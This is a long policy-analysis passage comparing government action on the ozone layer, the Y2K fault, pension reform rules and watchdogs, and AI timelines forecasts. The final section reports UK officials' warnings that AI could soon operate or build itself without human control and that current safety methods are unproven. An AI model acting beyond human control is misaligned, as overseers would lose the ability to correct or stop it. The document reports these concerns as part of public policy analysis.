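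Every country has since ratified the protocol. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN's environment programme sponsor a scientific assessment every four years. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports the 2022 edition's projection that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next edition is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*.

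Recovery takes this long because the banned chemicals stay in the atmosphere for decades, as UNEP explains. A small hole in one year is weak evidence of recovery, and WMO (2025) attributes the low ozone loss of 2024 partly to natural variation. The longer trend is more convincing, because since about 2000 the level of ozone-depleting substances over the Antarctic has fallen by about a third relative to the level before the hole appeared.

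### The year 2000 computer fault

Early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory. On 1 January 2000, a computer that read "00" as 1900 might calculate that a loan was a century overdue or that a pensioner had not been born. Some programmers had warned of this since the 1970s, but most organisations began repairs only in the second half of the 1990s. The delay was partly sensible, because they expected to replace much of their software before 2000.

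The Social Security Administration started work on the year 2000 problem unusually early. In 1989 its staff found that a program for recovering overpayments could not handle dates after 1999, and in December 1998 President Clinton announced that the agency's payment system was ready. Over the same period, Congress left the shortfall in the pension scheme the agency runs alone. The agency could repair its software without asking anybody to accept a smaller pension.

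The US government as a whole accepted the Y2K forecast later. Congress's auditors added the fault to their list of high-risk problems in February 1997, and Clinton set up a council to coordinate the work a year later. The companies and agencies that owned the computers paid for most of the work, and they would also have suffered if the computers had failed. The government spent about $8.5 billion on its own systems, and official estimates put the national total at about $100 billion. Worldwide estimates range from $300 billion to $600 billion, but these were little more than informed guesses.

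Very little went wrong. The United States lost data from some spy satellites for a few days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome screening results. People have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or there was never going to be one.

The economist John Quiggin argued that much of the spending on year-2000 computer repairs was unnecessary. Small businesses and schools that had done almost nothing had few problems, and so did countries such as Italy and Russia, which had started late and spent much less. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries depended less on computers and used software that suppliers had already corrected for customers elsewhere. The fault was real. Some systems failed when testers set their clocks forward, and some shops' card machines had rejected credit cards that expired in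 2000.

Both sides are probably right, because some computers needed fixing before 2000 and others could wait. A school lost nothing by waiting until January 2000 to correct its attendance records, since the work would cost about the same as in 1998. A bank could not safely wait to fix its payment system, because errors would spread to other banks and every programmer who could fix them would be busy. The total spending doesn't show how much went to each kind of system.

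### What separates timely from slow action

| | Colorado River | Climate change | Ozone layer | Year 2000 fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Rules expired in 2026, but no date for running dry | None | None | 1 January 2000 |
| Who pays | Present water users, and taxpayers who compensate them | Users and producers of fossil fuels | Makers and users of CFCs | Owners of the computers |
| Who gains | Water users throughout the basin, mostly later | People everywhere, mostly later | People everywhere, mostly later; makers of substitutes soon | Mostly the same owners, within a few years |
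| Parties needed | Seven states and the federal government for a lasting deal | All the large emitters | A few producing countries at first | Each owner could repair its own systems |
| Available substitute | Partial: saving, reuse and desalination | Poor in 1992; much better now, especially for electricity | Close to ready by 1987 | Corrected software |
| Reversibility | Reservoirs can refill, but only with wet years or lower use | Much of the warming lasts for centuries | Yes, over decades | Most faults repairable, some at high cost |

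Fixed deadlines do not explain why governments acted in time on some slow crises and late on others. Governments protected the ozone layer without a deadline, while the western states missed theirs. The reliability of the forecasts does not explain the difference either, since estimates of ozone loss varied far more than estimates of the river's long-term shortage. Nor is it enough to say that governments act sooner when damage is harder to reverse, because that alone would have made them act fastest on climate change.

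The cases where action came in time had two advantages. A workable substitute existed or was close, so nobody had to give up refrigerators or computers. The people who had to act also either gained from doing so or could recover the cost fairly easily. Computer owners protected their own businesses, and DuPont could sell replacements for the product it gave up. By contrast, farmers use about 70% of the Colorado River's water, and a farmer who gives some up so that Phoenix can keep its supply gains nothing unless somebody pays.

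The number of parties matters too, but it cannot explain the delay over pensions, because Congress needs no other country's consent to reform Social Security. Pensions look much more like the river in who would bear the burden of reform. There is no cheap substitute for a pension, and the people who would pay more or receive less now are often not the ones who would gain.

These explanations are plausible, but four cases are very little evidence. All four are well-known examples whose outcomes were already known, and others might show a different pattern. Calling two of them timely is debatable, because the ozone layer will take decades to recover and programmers ignored the date problem for years. The cases also can't show which advantage made the difference, because the advantages occur together. A good substitute, for example, lowers the cost of a ban and gives some companies a reason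 to support it.

With only four cases, chance alone could easily produce a feature that separates the two timely ones from the two slow ones. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with how fast people act and is equally likely to be present or absent in each case. It would have a one in eight chance of separating the two groups perfectly. With five such features, the chance that at least one would do so is 49%.

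## Can rules and watchdogs make governments act in time?

Canada, Sweden and Denmark all reformed their pensions long before the money ran out, even though pensions have no cheap substitute. Canada raised contributions straight away. Sweden and Denmark adopted formulas that adjust pensions or the retirement age as circumstances change, so that later governments would have fewer painful decisions to make. Other governments have only asked somebody to report on the distant future, hoping ministers would take notice.

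### Canada raises contributions early

In the mid-1990s the chief actuary of the Canada Pension Plan, the country's main public pension scheme, warned that its reserves would run out by 2015. Employees and employers together were paying less than 6% of covered earnings. The rate was already due to rise gradually to 10.1% by 2016, and projections showed it reaching 14.2% in 2030.

Department of Finance Canada's *Draft Legislation to Amend the Canada Pension Plan Tabled* (1997) describes what the federal government and most provinces agreed instead. The rate would rise to 9.9% within six years and stay there. Reserves would grow from two years' worth of benefits to about five, and a new board, at arm's length from government, would invest the money in a range of securities. Until then the plan had lent its surplus to the provinces at the federal government's low interest rate. The reform trimmed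 some future benefits but spared everyone already drawing a pension. In the Commons debate on openparliament.ca (1997), one speaker called this an important message "so that we do not alarm current seniors".

This reform was a policy investment. The schedule in Department of Justice Canada's *Canada Pension Plan* raises the contribution rate from 5.6% in 1996 to 9.4% in 2002 and 9.9% in 2003. An employee earning $35,000 therefore went from paying about $880 a year to about $1,560, and the employer paid the same amount. But the old schedule probably made the reform easier to accept, because without the reform rates would still have risen, more slowly but further. The American payroll tax, by contrast, stays at 12.4% if Congress does nothing.

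The change needed the consent of two thirds of the provinces, with two thirds of the population. All ten provinces except British Columbia and Saskatchewan agreed. The finance minister, Paul Martin, published the draft in February 1997, but it lapsed when the prime minister called an election in April. The government kept its majority, though the economy was growing and the opposition was divided, so the result doesn't show that voters liked the increase. The government brought the bill back in September, and the law was in force by January 1998, about three years after the actuary's warning and 17 years before the projected depletion date. Two later actuarial reports confirmed that 9.9% should be enough, according to the Canadian Museum of History.

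Canada also has a rule for future shortfalls, according to De Tavernier and Boulhol's 2021 review of automatic pension rules for the OECD. Every three years the chief actuary calculates the lowest contribution rate that would pay for the next 75 years of pensions. If that is above the legal rate, the federal and provincial finance ministers have to agree on a remedy. If they can't, pensions stop rising with inflation for three years and contributions go up by half the difference. With a legal rate of 9.9% and a necessary rate of 10.3%, for example, workers and employers would pay 10.1%.

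The rule has never been triggered. It should shorten any war of attrition, though, because deadlock would hurt both contributors and pensioners within months of a bad forecast, possibly decades before the money ran out.

### How Sweden's automatic balance works

Sweden's pension reform began in 1991 with a working group from all the parties in parliament. In 1994 five of them, which together held more than four fifths of the seats, agreed on the principles, and parliament passed the main laws in 1998. Workers and employers now pay a fixed share of earnings. Most of it is credited to an account in the worker's name, which grows in line with average wages. The account exists only on paper, because the scheme is pay-as-you-go. When the worker retires, the pensions agency converts the balance into a yearly pension, which is smaller if people of that age are living longer.

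A formula has an advantage over a fixed timetable because it responds to what happens, not to what forecasters expected. The OECD's *Recent pension reforms* notes that in 1994 the United Nations expected women in today's OECD countries to have 2.01 children each by 2025, while the latest estimate is 1.46. Life expectancy at 65 has also been rising at little more than half its earlier pace since about 2012, so a timetable set in 2005 could easily have raised the retirement age too fast.

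Sweden's accounts can still promise too much, because they grow with the average wage even if the number of workers falls. Parliament therefore added an automatic balance in 2001. Each year the pensions agency calculates:

**balance ratio = (contribution asset + reserve fund) ÷ pension liability**

The liability is everything the scheme owes to workers and pensioners. The contribution asset is an estimate of how much of that debt future contributions can support. Suppose contributions are 100 billion kronor a year, and the scheme pays each krona out as a pension 32 years later on average. In a steady state the scheme would always owe 32 years' worth of contributions, so the contribution asset is 3,200 billion. If the reserve fund holds 265 billion and the liability is 3,500 billion, the ratio is (3,200 + 265) ÷ 3,500, or 0.99, which means the scheme owes about 1% more than it can cover.

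A ratio below 1 sets off a brake, which slows the growth of both accounts and pensions. De Tavernier and Boulhol give an example in which wages grow by 2% and the scheme needs a correction of 1%. Since 2017 the agency has spread the correction over three years, so accounts grow by 1.66% a year instead of 2%. Pensions in payment rise by 1.6 percentage points less than accounts do, because the scheme counts on that much growth in advance when it sets a new pension. This makes pensioners very sensitive to a small correction:

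| | Growth of accounts | Change in pensions | A monthly pension of 15,000 kronor becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.00% | +0.40% | 15,060 |
| Whole correction in one year | 0.98% | −0.62% | 14,907 |
| First year of three | 1.66% | +0.06% | 15,009 |

When the ratio recovers, accounts and pensions grow faster than wage growth alone would raise them, until they reach the level they would have had without the brake. No stage requires a vote, though parliament can always change the formula.

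### Denmark's rising pension age

In 2006 the main Danish parties agreed to link the pension age to life expectancy, so that people could expect about 14½ years of retirement. If 60-year-olds can expect to live to 84½, for example, the target pension age is 70. Every five years parliament votes on the next increase, of half a year or a year, which takes effect 15 years later.

Denmark's retirement age is now 67 and will rise to 68 in 2030 and 69 in 2035. BBC's *Denmark to raise retirement age to highest in Europe* reports that parliament voted 81 to 21 in May 2025 to raise it to 70 in 2040 for everyone born after 1970. Most of those people had at least 15 years' notice. In Jacobs's terms, the increase is closer to a delayed redistribution than to a policy investment, because it takes almost nothing from anyone today.

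Denmark's finance ministry, Finansministeriet, calculates that with the link, the government could permanently spend 1.3% of GDP a year more than it plans to. If the pension age stayed at 70 after 2040, there would instead be a shortfall of 1.0%. As a compromise, a government commission proposed in 2022 that the link should raise the age half as fast after 2040. People who were then 18 could expect to retire at 72½ instead of 74½, according to the employment ministry's summary, *En troværdig og fremtidssikret levetidsindeksering af folkepensionsalderen*. The government could still permanently spend 0.5% of GDP a year more than planned.

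Political support has been less steady than the vote suggests. The employment minister, Ane Halsboe-Jørgensen, said in 2025 that her Social Democrats would not vote for another increase under the present system, according to HRD's *Denmark to raise retirement age to 70 by 2040*. In Politiken's *Eksperter advarer politikerne* (2026), three prominent figures in Danish economics predict a revolt once people realise how steeply the age will rise. But the four governing parties and two opposition parties reconfirmed the link in August 2026, after a dispute during talks on a new government, according to B.T.'s *Regeringen og blå partier genbekræfter forlig om pensionsalder* (2026).

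Three months later the government softened the effect on the people due to feel it first. The earliest age for a special early pension, meant for people who started work young, was due to rise from 64 to 65 at the start of 2027. Jyllands-Posten's *Finanslov giver flere penge til folkepensionister og folk på Arnepension* (2026) reports that under a budget deal it will stay at 64 for people born between 1963 and 1965. They are among the first Danes whose ordinary pension age, 68, is set by the link. The link's hardest test will come when people have to wait for an ordinary pension because of it, which has not happened yet.

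### What happened when rules began to hurt

De Tavernier and Boulhol found that 24 of 38 OECD countries had at least one automatic adjustment rule, but this count overstates how common the rules are. Seven of the 24 qualify only because people save in individual accounts, where a longer life automatically means a smaller yearly pension. The United States qualifies because Social Security must cut benefits when its reserves run out.

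By 2021, 19 countries had tried such a rule, excluding the seven but including Spain and Slovakia, which had adopted rules and dropped them. Governments in at least six of the 19 had suspended, weakened or abolished a rule, and Germany had done so more than once. In Sweden, the 2008 financial crisis reduced the value of the reserve fund, and the balance ratio fell below 1. Politicians softened the formula before it took effect, but pensions still fell by about 3% in 2010 and over 4% in 2011, before adjusting for inflation. The government then cut taxes on pensions, which moved part of the cost to the general budget.

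Spain's rule imposed much smaller losses and did not last. In 2013 the government, without wide support from other parties, linked pension increases to the scheme's income and spending, with a minimum increase of 0.25% a year. The scheme was already short of money, so pensioners got the minimum every year from 2014 to 2017. They protested as prices rose faster than their pensions, and after the government changed, parliament went back to raising pensions fully in line with inflation. Parliament also suspended a second formula, which would have lowered new pensions as life expectancy rose, before it had affected anyone.

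Some governments thought a one-for-one link between retirement age and life expectancy was unfair. Suppose people work for 44 years and are retired for 22, and life expectancy rises by three years. Under a one-for-one link, they work for 47 years and are still retired for 22. If only two thirds of the gain goes to work, they work for 46 years and are retired for 23, which keeps the original ratio of two to one. The Netherlands switched to a two-thirds link in 2019. Slovakia abolished its one-for-one link after three years, but by 2025 it was again on the OECD's list of countries with a link, according to The Portugal News (2025).

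The United States tried a similar approach with Medicare. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula that set a yearly target for spending on doctors. The target rose roughly in line with the economy, and if spending exceeded it, the fees paid to doctors would fall until spending returned to the target. Fees fell by about 5% in 2002, and doctors' groups warned that their members would stop taking Medicare patients. From 2003 Congress overrode every further cut, 17 times in all.

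Congress usually postponed the cut in Medicare's payments to doctors without writing off the excess spending that had triggered it, so the next scheduled cut was larger. By 2015 doctors faced a 21% reduction, and large majorities of both parties voted to repeal the formula behind the cuts. The formula had probably still saved a little money, because Congress generally looked for savings elsewhere to pay for each postponement. Some of those savings, such as the pension smoothing of 2010, were illusory.

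In 2010 Congress also created a 15-member board to limit Medicare spending. If spending per patient was forecast to grow faster than a target, the board would have to propose savings, which would take effect unless Congress found equal savings or a large Senate majority rejected them. Opponents said that unelected officials would ration care, although the law forbade it. Spending grew slowly enough that the rule never applied, and no president appointed any members. Congress abolished the board in 2018, before it had cut any spending.

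### Why some rules lasted

Whether a rule survived seems to have depended more on agreement between the parties likely to govern next than on how gentle the rule was. Sweden's rule survived, with changes, even though it actually cut pensions, while Spain's did not survive even though pensioners lost much less each year. The five Swedish parties had all helped to design the rule, so none could easily campaign against it, whereas in Spain a new government could blame its predecessor.

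Agreement between parties isn't enough, though. Both American parties had voted for the Medicare formula in 1997, and the Danish parties that support the pension link have already weakened it slightly. Under the Medicare formula, each postponement also made the next cut harder to accept. Italy planned to update its pension formula only every ten years, and the first update, due in 2005, was so large that the government put it off until 2010. Small, frequent corrections avoid this problem, and so does Denmark's 15 years' notice.

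De Tavernier and Boulhol also advise governments to put a pension scheme's finances in order first and then add a rule to keep them that way. Spain used its rule to close an existing gap, so its pensioners saw a permanent squeeze on their pensions rather than the temporary one Swedes saw. Canada first raised contributions to a level that should last and kept its automatic rule as a backup.

These comparisons cover a few countries, and some rules may have lasted only because they haven't been tested. Finland's balancing rule, for example, raises contributions if reserves fall below 20% of a year's spending, but they were at 65% in 2021. Despite the reversals, governments are still adopting automatic rules. OECD's *Old-age pensions* reports from a 2026 survey that many are doing so, although measures that are part of a long-term savings plan are less common than other pension measures.

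### Watchdogs and offices for the future

Automatic rules need a parliament willing to pass them. A watchdog that can warn but not decide is much easier to create, and it should be judged by whether any government acted differently because of it.

Since 2004, New Zealand's Treasury has had to publish a statement at least every four years on the public finances over at least the next 40 years. The head of the Treasury is responsible for it, so a minister can't suppress an awkward projection. Boston and Prebble (2013), in *The Role and Importance of Long-Term Fiscal Planning*, point out that the government has no explicit duty to respond. It usually does, but with a press release or a section in its yearly fiscal strategy.

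The 2013 statement projected that public pensions would rise from just over 4% of GDP in 2010 to about 8% in 2060. John Key, prime minister from 2008 to 2016, had promised to resign rather than raise the pension age. His successor, Bill English, had responded to the 2013 statement as finance minister, and in 2017 he proposed raising the age from 65 to 67 by 2040. The statements may have influenced him, but he lost office that year, the next government dropped the idea, and after more than twenty years of statements the age is still 65.

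Boston and Prebble (Prebble worked on the 2013 statement) accept that information alone may achieve little when voters would have to pay for something that benefits others. They still think the problem can be overstated, because many of the people who will bear the cost in 40 years can already vote. Even selfish older voters have reason to care about them, because young New Zealanders who face very high taxes can emigrate, leaving fewer people to pay for pensions.

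Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993. Its 17 MPs respond to a government report on the future once in each parliamentary term. The committee seldom handles bills, so it is difficult to trace decisions to it. Finland passed a strong pension reform that links the retirement age to life expectancy from 2030, but employers' and workers' organisations negotiated it. The committee may have made MPs more used to thinking about distant problems, but that effect is hard to measure.

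The Welsh Future Generations Commissioner may have influenced a major government decision. A 2015 law requires public bodies in Wales to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, which the commissioner can review and make recommendations on but can't veto. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport that would have cost well over £1 billion. In 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road, although the inspector who ran the public inquiry had recommended building it. Drakeford cited both the cost and the damage to the environment, so he might have rejected it without Howe's opposition. Cancelling the road also saved money immediately, which made it an easier decision than raising a tax.

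*Governing for the End of the Month or the End of the World?* (Chalali, 2026) recommends creating "institutional guardians for future generations" more widely. Israel's experience suggests that guardians with more power can be short-lived. Its commissioner for future generations, appointed in 2001, could ask for time to examine a bill before parliament voted on it. When his term ended in 2006, parliament did not appoint a successor, and it later abolished the post.

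Canada's chief actuary has had more effect on pensions than any of these bodies, probably because ministers had to meet and review the plan on a fixed schedule. But a forecaster whose figures can force a decision also comes under more pressure. The government dismissed the chief actuary in 1998. De Tavernier and Boulhol cite an account in which he claimed that officials had pressed him to change his assumptions after his first calculations showed that the contribution rate was slightly too low. De Tavernier and Boulhol recommend that whoever calculates the figures should be independent and publish the method. Sweden reduces the risk by calculating its balance ratio mostly from current data, which leaves fewer assumptions to argue about.

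### Binding the next majority

The main democratic objection to automatic rules is that they let one parliament decide for the next. When the Danish parties agreed in 2006 to link the pension age to life expectancy, the oldest people who will have to wait until 70 were 35, and the youngest people affected had not been born. Danish practice makes such decisions harder to undo, because parties that sign a political settlement expect a veto over changes to it. This convention protects the later pension age, but it can also block savings. In October 2026 the government gave up a plan to tighten the rules for senior pensions, which go to older people with little capacity for work, because it needed the other signatories' consent (B.T.'s *Regeringen opgiver strammere krav til seniorpension* (2026)).

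A formula also determines who bears a risk, which is a political choice even if it looks technical. Low earners tend to die younger, and according to OECD estimates that De Tavernier and Boulhol cite, a typical three-year gap in life expectancy at retirement lowers a low earner's total pension by 13% relative to a high earner's. They argue that linking the pension age to life expectancy doesn't worsen this disadvantage as long as everyone's life expectancy rises by about the same amount. But the gap in life expectancy has been widening in Finland, Norway and the United States.

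Defenders reply that parliament can change a rule whenever it likes, as the Spanish and Slovak parliaments did. The rule only determines what happens if parliament does nothing, and politicians who want to undo it have to explain how they would pay for the change. This argument is strong for Denmark, where parliament votes on every increase, and for Canada, where ministers can agree on any other remedy that closes the gap. It is weaker for the Medicare board, because Congress would have had to find equal savings or assemble an unusually large majority.

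Later majorities are also constrained when there is no formula. Children and people not yet born will have to pay for pension promises they can't vote on. If Congress does nothing about Social Security, a rule made before any current member took office will cut benefits when the reserves run out, including benefits for people who have already retired.

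## How do forecasts of AI progress compare, and do governments accept them?

Canada's chief actuary can calculate the contribution rate that would pay for the next 75 years of pensions, so ministers can argue about what to do rather than about the figure. AI forecasters still disagree about the basic figure in an AI timelines forecast, which is the date when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, such as being able to replace the best human AI researchers. In November 2026, one well-known group expected AI to be able to replace those researchers in 2027. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, taken in 2023, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047.

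### How forecasters arrive at a date

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed the main methods for RAND, an American research organisation. (Language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers then checked and revised.)

The simplest way to forecast AI progress is to extend a trend. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software tasks that the best systems complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human professional. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) puts it at 12 hours in February 2026. If it kept doubling every seven months, it would reach a 40-hour working week in February 2027 and about two and a half weeks by the end of that year. If it doubled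 every four months, it would reach a week by September 2026 and more than 13 weeks by the end of 2027.

It is much harder to say how long a task AI must be able to complete before a company no longer needs human programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this a huge weakness of the method and doubt any finite length would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work at the leading companies.

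Other forecasters start from computing power. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compared the computing needed to train a human-level system with estimates of what the brain uses, and projected when somebody could afford that much. Estimates for the brain differ by several powers of ten. The computing power used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year. At fivefold growth, a forecaster who underestimated the requirement by a factor of 1,000 would predict a date a little over four years too early. If spending levelled off and computing power only doubled every two years, the date would be 20 years too early.

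Tom Davidson extended this approach in 2023 by modelling a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. His results depend heavily on how much of that research AI can take over, and AI companies hold most of the data needed to measure this.

Surveys avoid such modelling by asking researchers for their own estimates, but the answers depend heavily on the question. The researchers who gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task gave 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires firms to adopt the machines, but that hardly explains the 69-year difference.

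Anyone can submit predictions and build up a record on forecasting sites such as Metaculus. The combined Metaculus forecasts have been well calibrated on settled questions, most of them short-term. In early 2026, the site's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, was about 2033. But each question needs a precise test to settle it, and Sarma and colleagues think these tests set a lower bar than most definitions of AGI, which makes the dates earlier.

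### The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small American forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of rapid AI progress. When it was published, the forecasters thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, although their median dates were somewhat later.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning a system good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much, just as the Social Security trustees' projections assume that existing law stays in place.

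Their main new evidence was a METR study of the AI company Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, based on a combined set of tests (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed.

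Lifland and colleagues estimated from this that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. They counted 80% of the 0.9 increase in overall speed, or about 0.7, as AI's contribution. An advance that took a company two years at the old pace would then take 14 months, or less if AI kept getting more useful. With the ends of METR's range, the same calculation gives 1.4 to 2.4. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were, the overall speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 AI would be adding less than a tenth to the old pace. METR also removed from the public version the evidence behind its judgement that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration.

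The group then used several methods to estimate a date from the speed-up. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027. The trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated gave late 2027, and the trend in staff reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. The group's full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate.

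The agreement between these dates is less reassuring than it looks, because several of the methods use evidence from the same company. Staff reports of how much time AI saves can also be wrong. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools are much better now, but people may still be poor judges of the time they save.

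### How far the dates have moved

| Forecast | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| Survey: machines outperform people at every task | 2060 (2022 survey) | 2047 (2023 survey) |
| Survey: full automation of labour | 2164 (2022 survey) | 2116 (2023 survey) |
| Metaculus: AGI | About 2070 (in 2020) | About 2033 (in early 2026) |
| Cotra's method, using others' newer data | About 2050 (in 2020) | About 2030 (in 2025) |
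| Daniel Kokotajlo: AI that can replace programmers | Late 2029 (in December 2025) | Mid-2028 (in April 2026) |

The dates refer to different achievements, so comparing them is mostly useful within each row. In all five rows, the date moved earlier. The Metaculus date moved 37 years earlier in about six years. By contrast, an old joke about AI is that it is always 20 years away, and Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found some truth in this when they examined 95 earlier predictions. Forecasters tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were asked, and experts did no better than anyone else.

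Forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. In late 2025, Kokotajlo moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. By April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, he had made his date for automated programming over a year earlier. By November, he and his colleagues had returned to 2027 as their date for the superhuman researcher.

Frequent revisions can be a sign of honest forecasting. But forecasters who use their information well should be surprised roughly as often in one direction as in the other, so a long run of revisions towards earlier dates suggests that most forecasters reacted too slowly to new information. The next revision won't necessarily be towards an earlier date.

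Nobody can yet score a forecast of human-level AI, but some nearer-term predictions can now be checked. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that by early 2026 progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July. The scenario, published in April 2025, had AI go from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the change would run from about the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029, and at 75%, from August 2027 to the end of 2028.

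That is a respectable result for a forecast that many people considered absurd, although the forecasters graded themselves. Their formal model did worse. In August 2026, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. If METR's estimate is right, the model failed badly within three months. Lifland and colleagues admitted this and had reached no firm conclusion about why, which is a good reason not to rely on the exact months in their new forecast.

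### The contrast with population forecasts

| | Population forecasts | AI timelines forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Follow people already alive, then add births and migrants | Extend trends, or model how AI speeds up research |
| Track record | Decades of forecasts, fairly accurate for people of working age | Some short-term predictions, but no result for human-level AI |
| Definition | Anyone can agree on who is over 64 | Several rival definitions, with dates decades apart |
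| Horizon | Often 25 to 75 years | From about one year to several decades |

The most important difference between AI and population forecasts is their mechanism, because AI forecasters have nothing as firm as a count of people already alive. The closest equivalent is computing power, since companies order chips and build data centres well before they use them. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing as one of the most robust signals available, but nobody knows exactly how capable AI will become with a given amount of computing power.

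Definitions of AGI make forecasts hard to compare because AI is much better at some things than at others. A system that beats people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or far from it, depending on how hard the other 20% are. Some apparent disputes disappear once forecasters specify what they are predicting. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

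AI forecasts can also change what they predict. A forecast of more pensioners has little effect on how many people grow old, but a forecast of imminent AGI attracts money and researchers, which may make AGI arrive sooner. It could also persuade governments to slow development, and then a forecast that was sound when published would look wrong.

### Are short timelines reliable enough to plan on?

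Lifland and colleagues consider it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow the development of the most advanced systems, because they don't believe companies will be able to make a superhuman AI researcher safe in time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in January 2026 that within one or two years AI would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields. Anthropic knows more about its own systems than outsiders do, but it also benefits when investors believe such forecasts.

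Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has argued that language models cannot reach human level because they don't understand the physical world and can't plan. He said in 2024 that reaching human level would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a different objection. They expect firms to be slow to adopt even very capable systems, as American factories were with electricity, which took two to four decades to raise productivity across the sector.

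The acceleration since late 2025 is evidence against the view that language models are about to plateau. It matters much less to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which is about how AI spreads through the economy rather than how it advances in the laboratory. Their argument is a weak reason to ignore short timelines, since a system could help somebody attack a hospital's computers long before most firms had reorganised around it.

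Sarma and colleagues consider the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates a robust signal, but any specific date a poor one. They suggest treating AI forecasts as defence planners treat a possible war over Taiwan, by preparing without first agreeing on its probability. This avoids much of the argument about dates, but a government still needs at least a rough probability to decide how much to spend on each contingency.

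The evidence suggests that planners can't safely rule out AI that outperforms experts at most tasks before 2030, and that no forecasting method is good enough to choose between 2027 and 2032 as the arrival date. A five-year difference in the date a pension fund runs out hardly affects the choice of policy, but the same difference for AI could determine whether there is time to pass a law.

### What the British government has accepted

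Britain has published scenarios rather than a forecast. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from June 2026, describes five futures, from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks by 2030. Officials and more than 70 experts made the original set in 2023. They chose five major uncertainties, gave each two extreme outcomes, and voted on the 13 of the 32 possible combinations that they considered plausible. The government did not publish the original set until 2025, and AI had changed so much by then that officials soon had to start on a new one.

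The Government Office for Science wants departments to use all five scenarios as a shared baseline for testing their plans. It calls the scenarios "not predictions", does not assess how likely they are, and warns that the report is not a statement of policy.

Outside the scenarios, the same document does forecast that AI will operate "even more autonomously" by 2030 and that the effects by then will clearly be profound. It also warns of serious and possibly existential harm if governments do not intervene. The British government has therefore accepted a forecast of the direction of change, without saying how far that change will go by any particular date.

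Ministers have gone further in speeches. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then the science and technology secretary, told the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, that AI capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight (Kendall, 2026, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*). She said that if the trend continued, by the end of 2027 AI would complete in hours what took software engineers weeks.

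This forecast gives a date, so anyone can check it. It was also fairly cautious, because if METR's measure doubled every eight months, it would rise from 12 hours to about 81, or two working weeks, by that date. But METR counts tasks that AI completes only half the time, and software is one of AI's strongest subjects. In the same speech, Kendall rejected slowing down, calling a pause in AI "a double betrayal" of British talent and interests, and promoted a £500 million fund for British AI companies.

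In November, the directors of the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, gave a more worrying account in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the Institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

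Andy Burnham had the letter published on 30 November and told a parliamentary committee the same day that AI "could be" near a "dangerous tipping point", at which it could build itself without human control. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) attributes this view to his conversations with the Institute and the heads of AI companies. His statement is the clearest expression of belief by a British leader so far, but he gave no date or probability.

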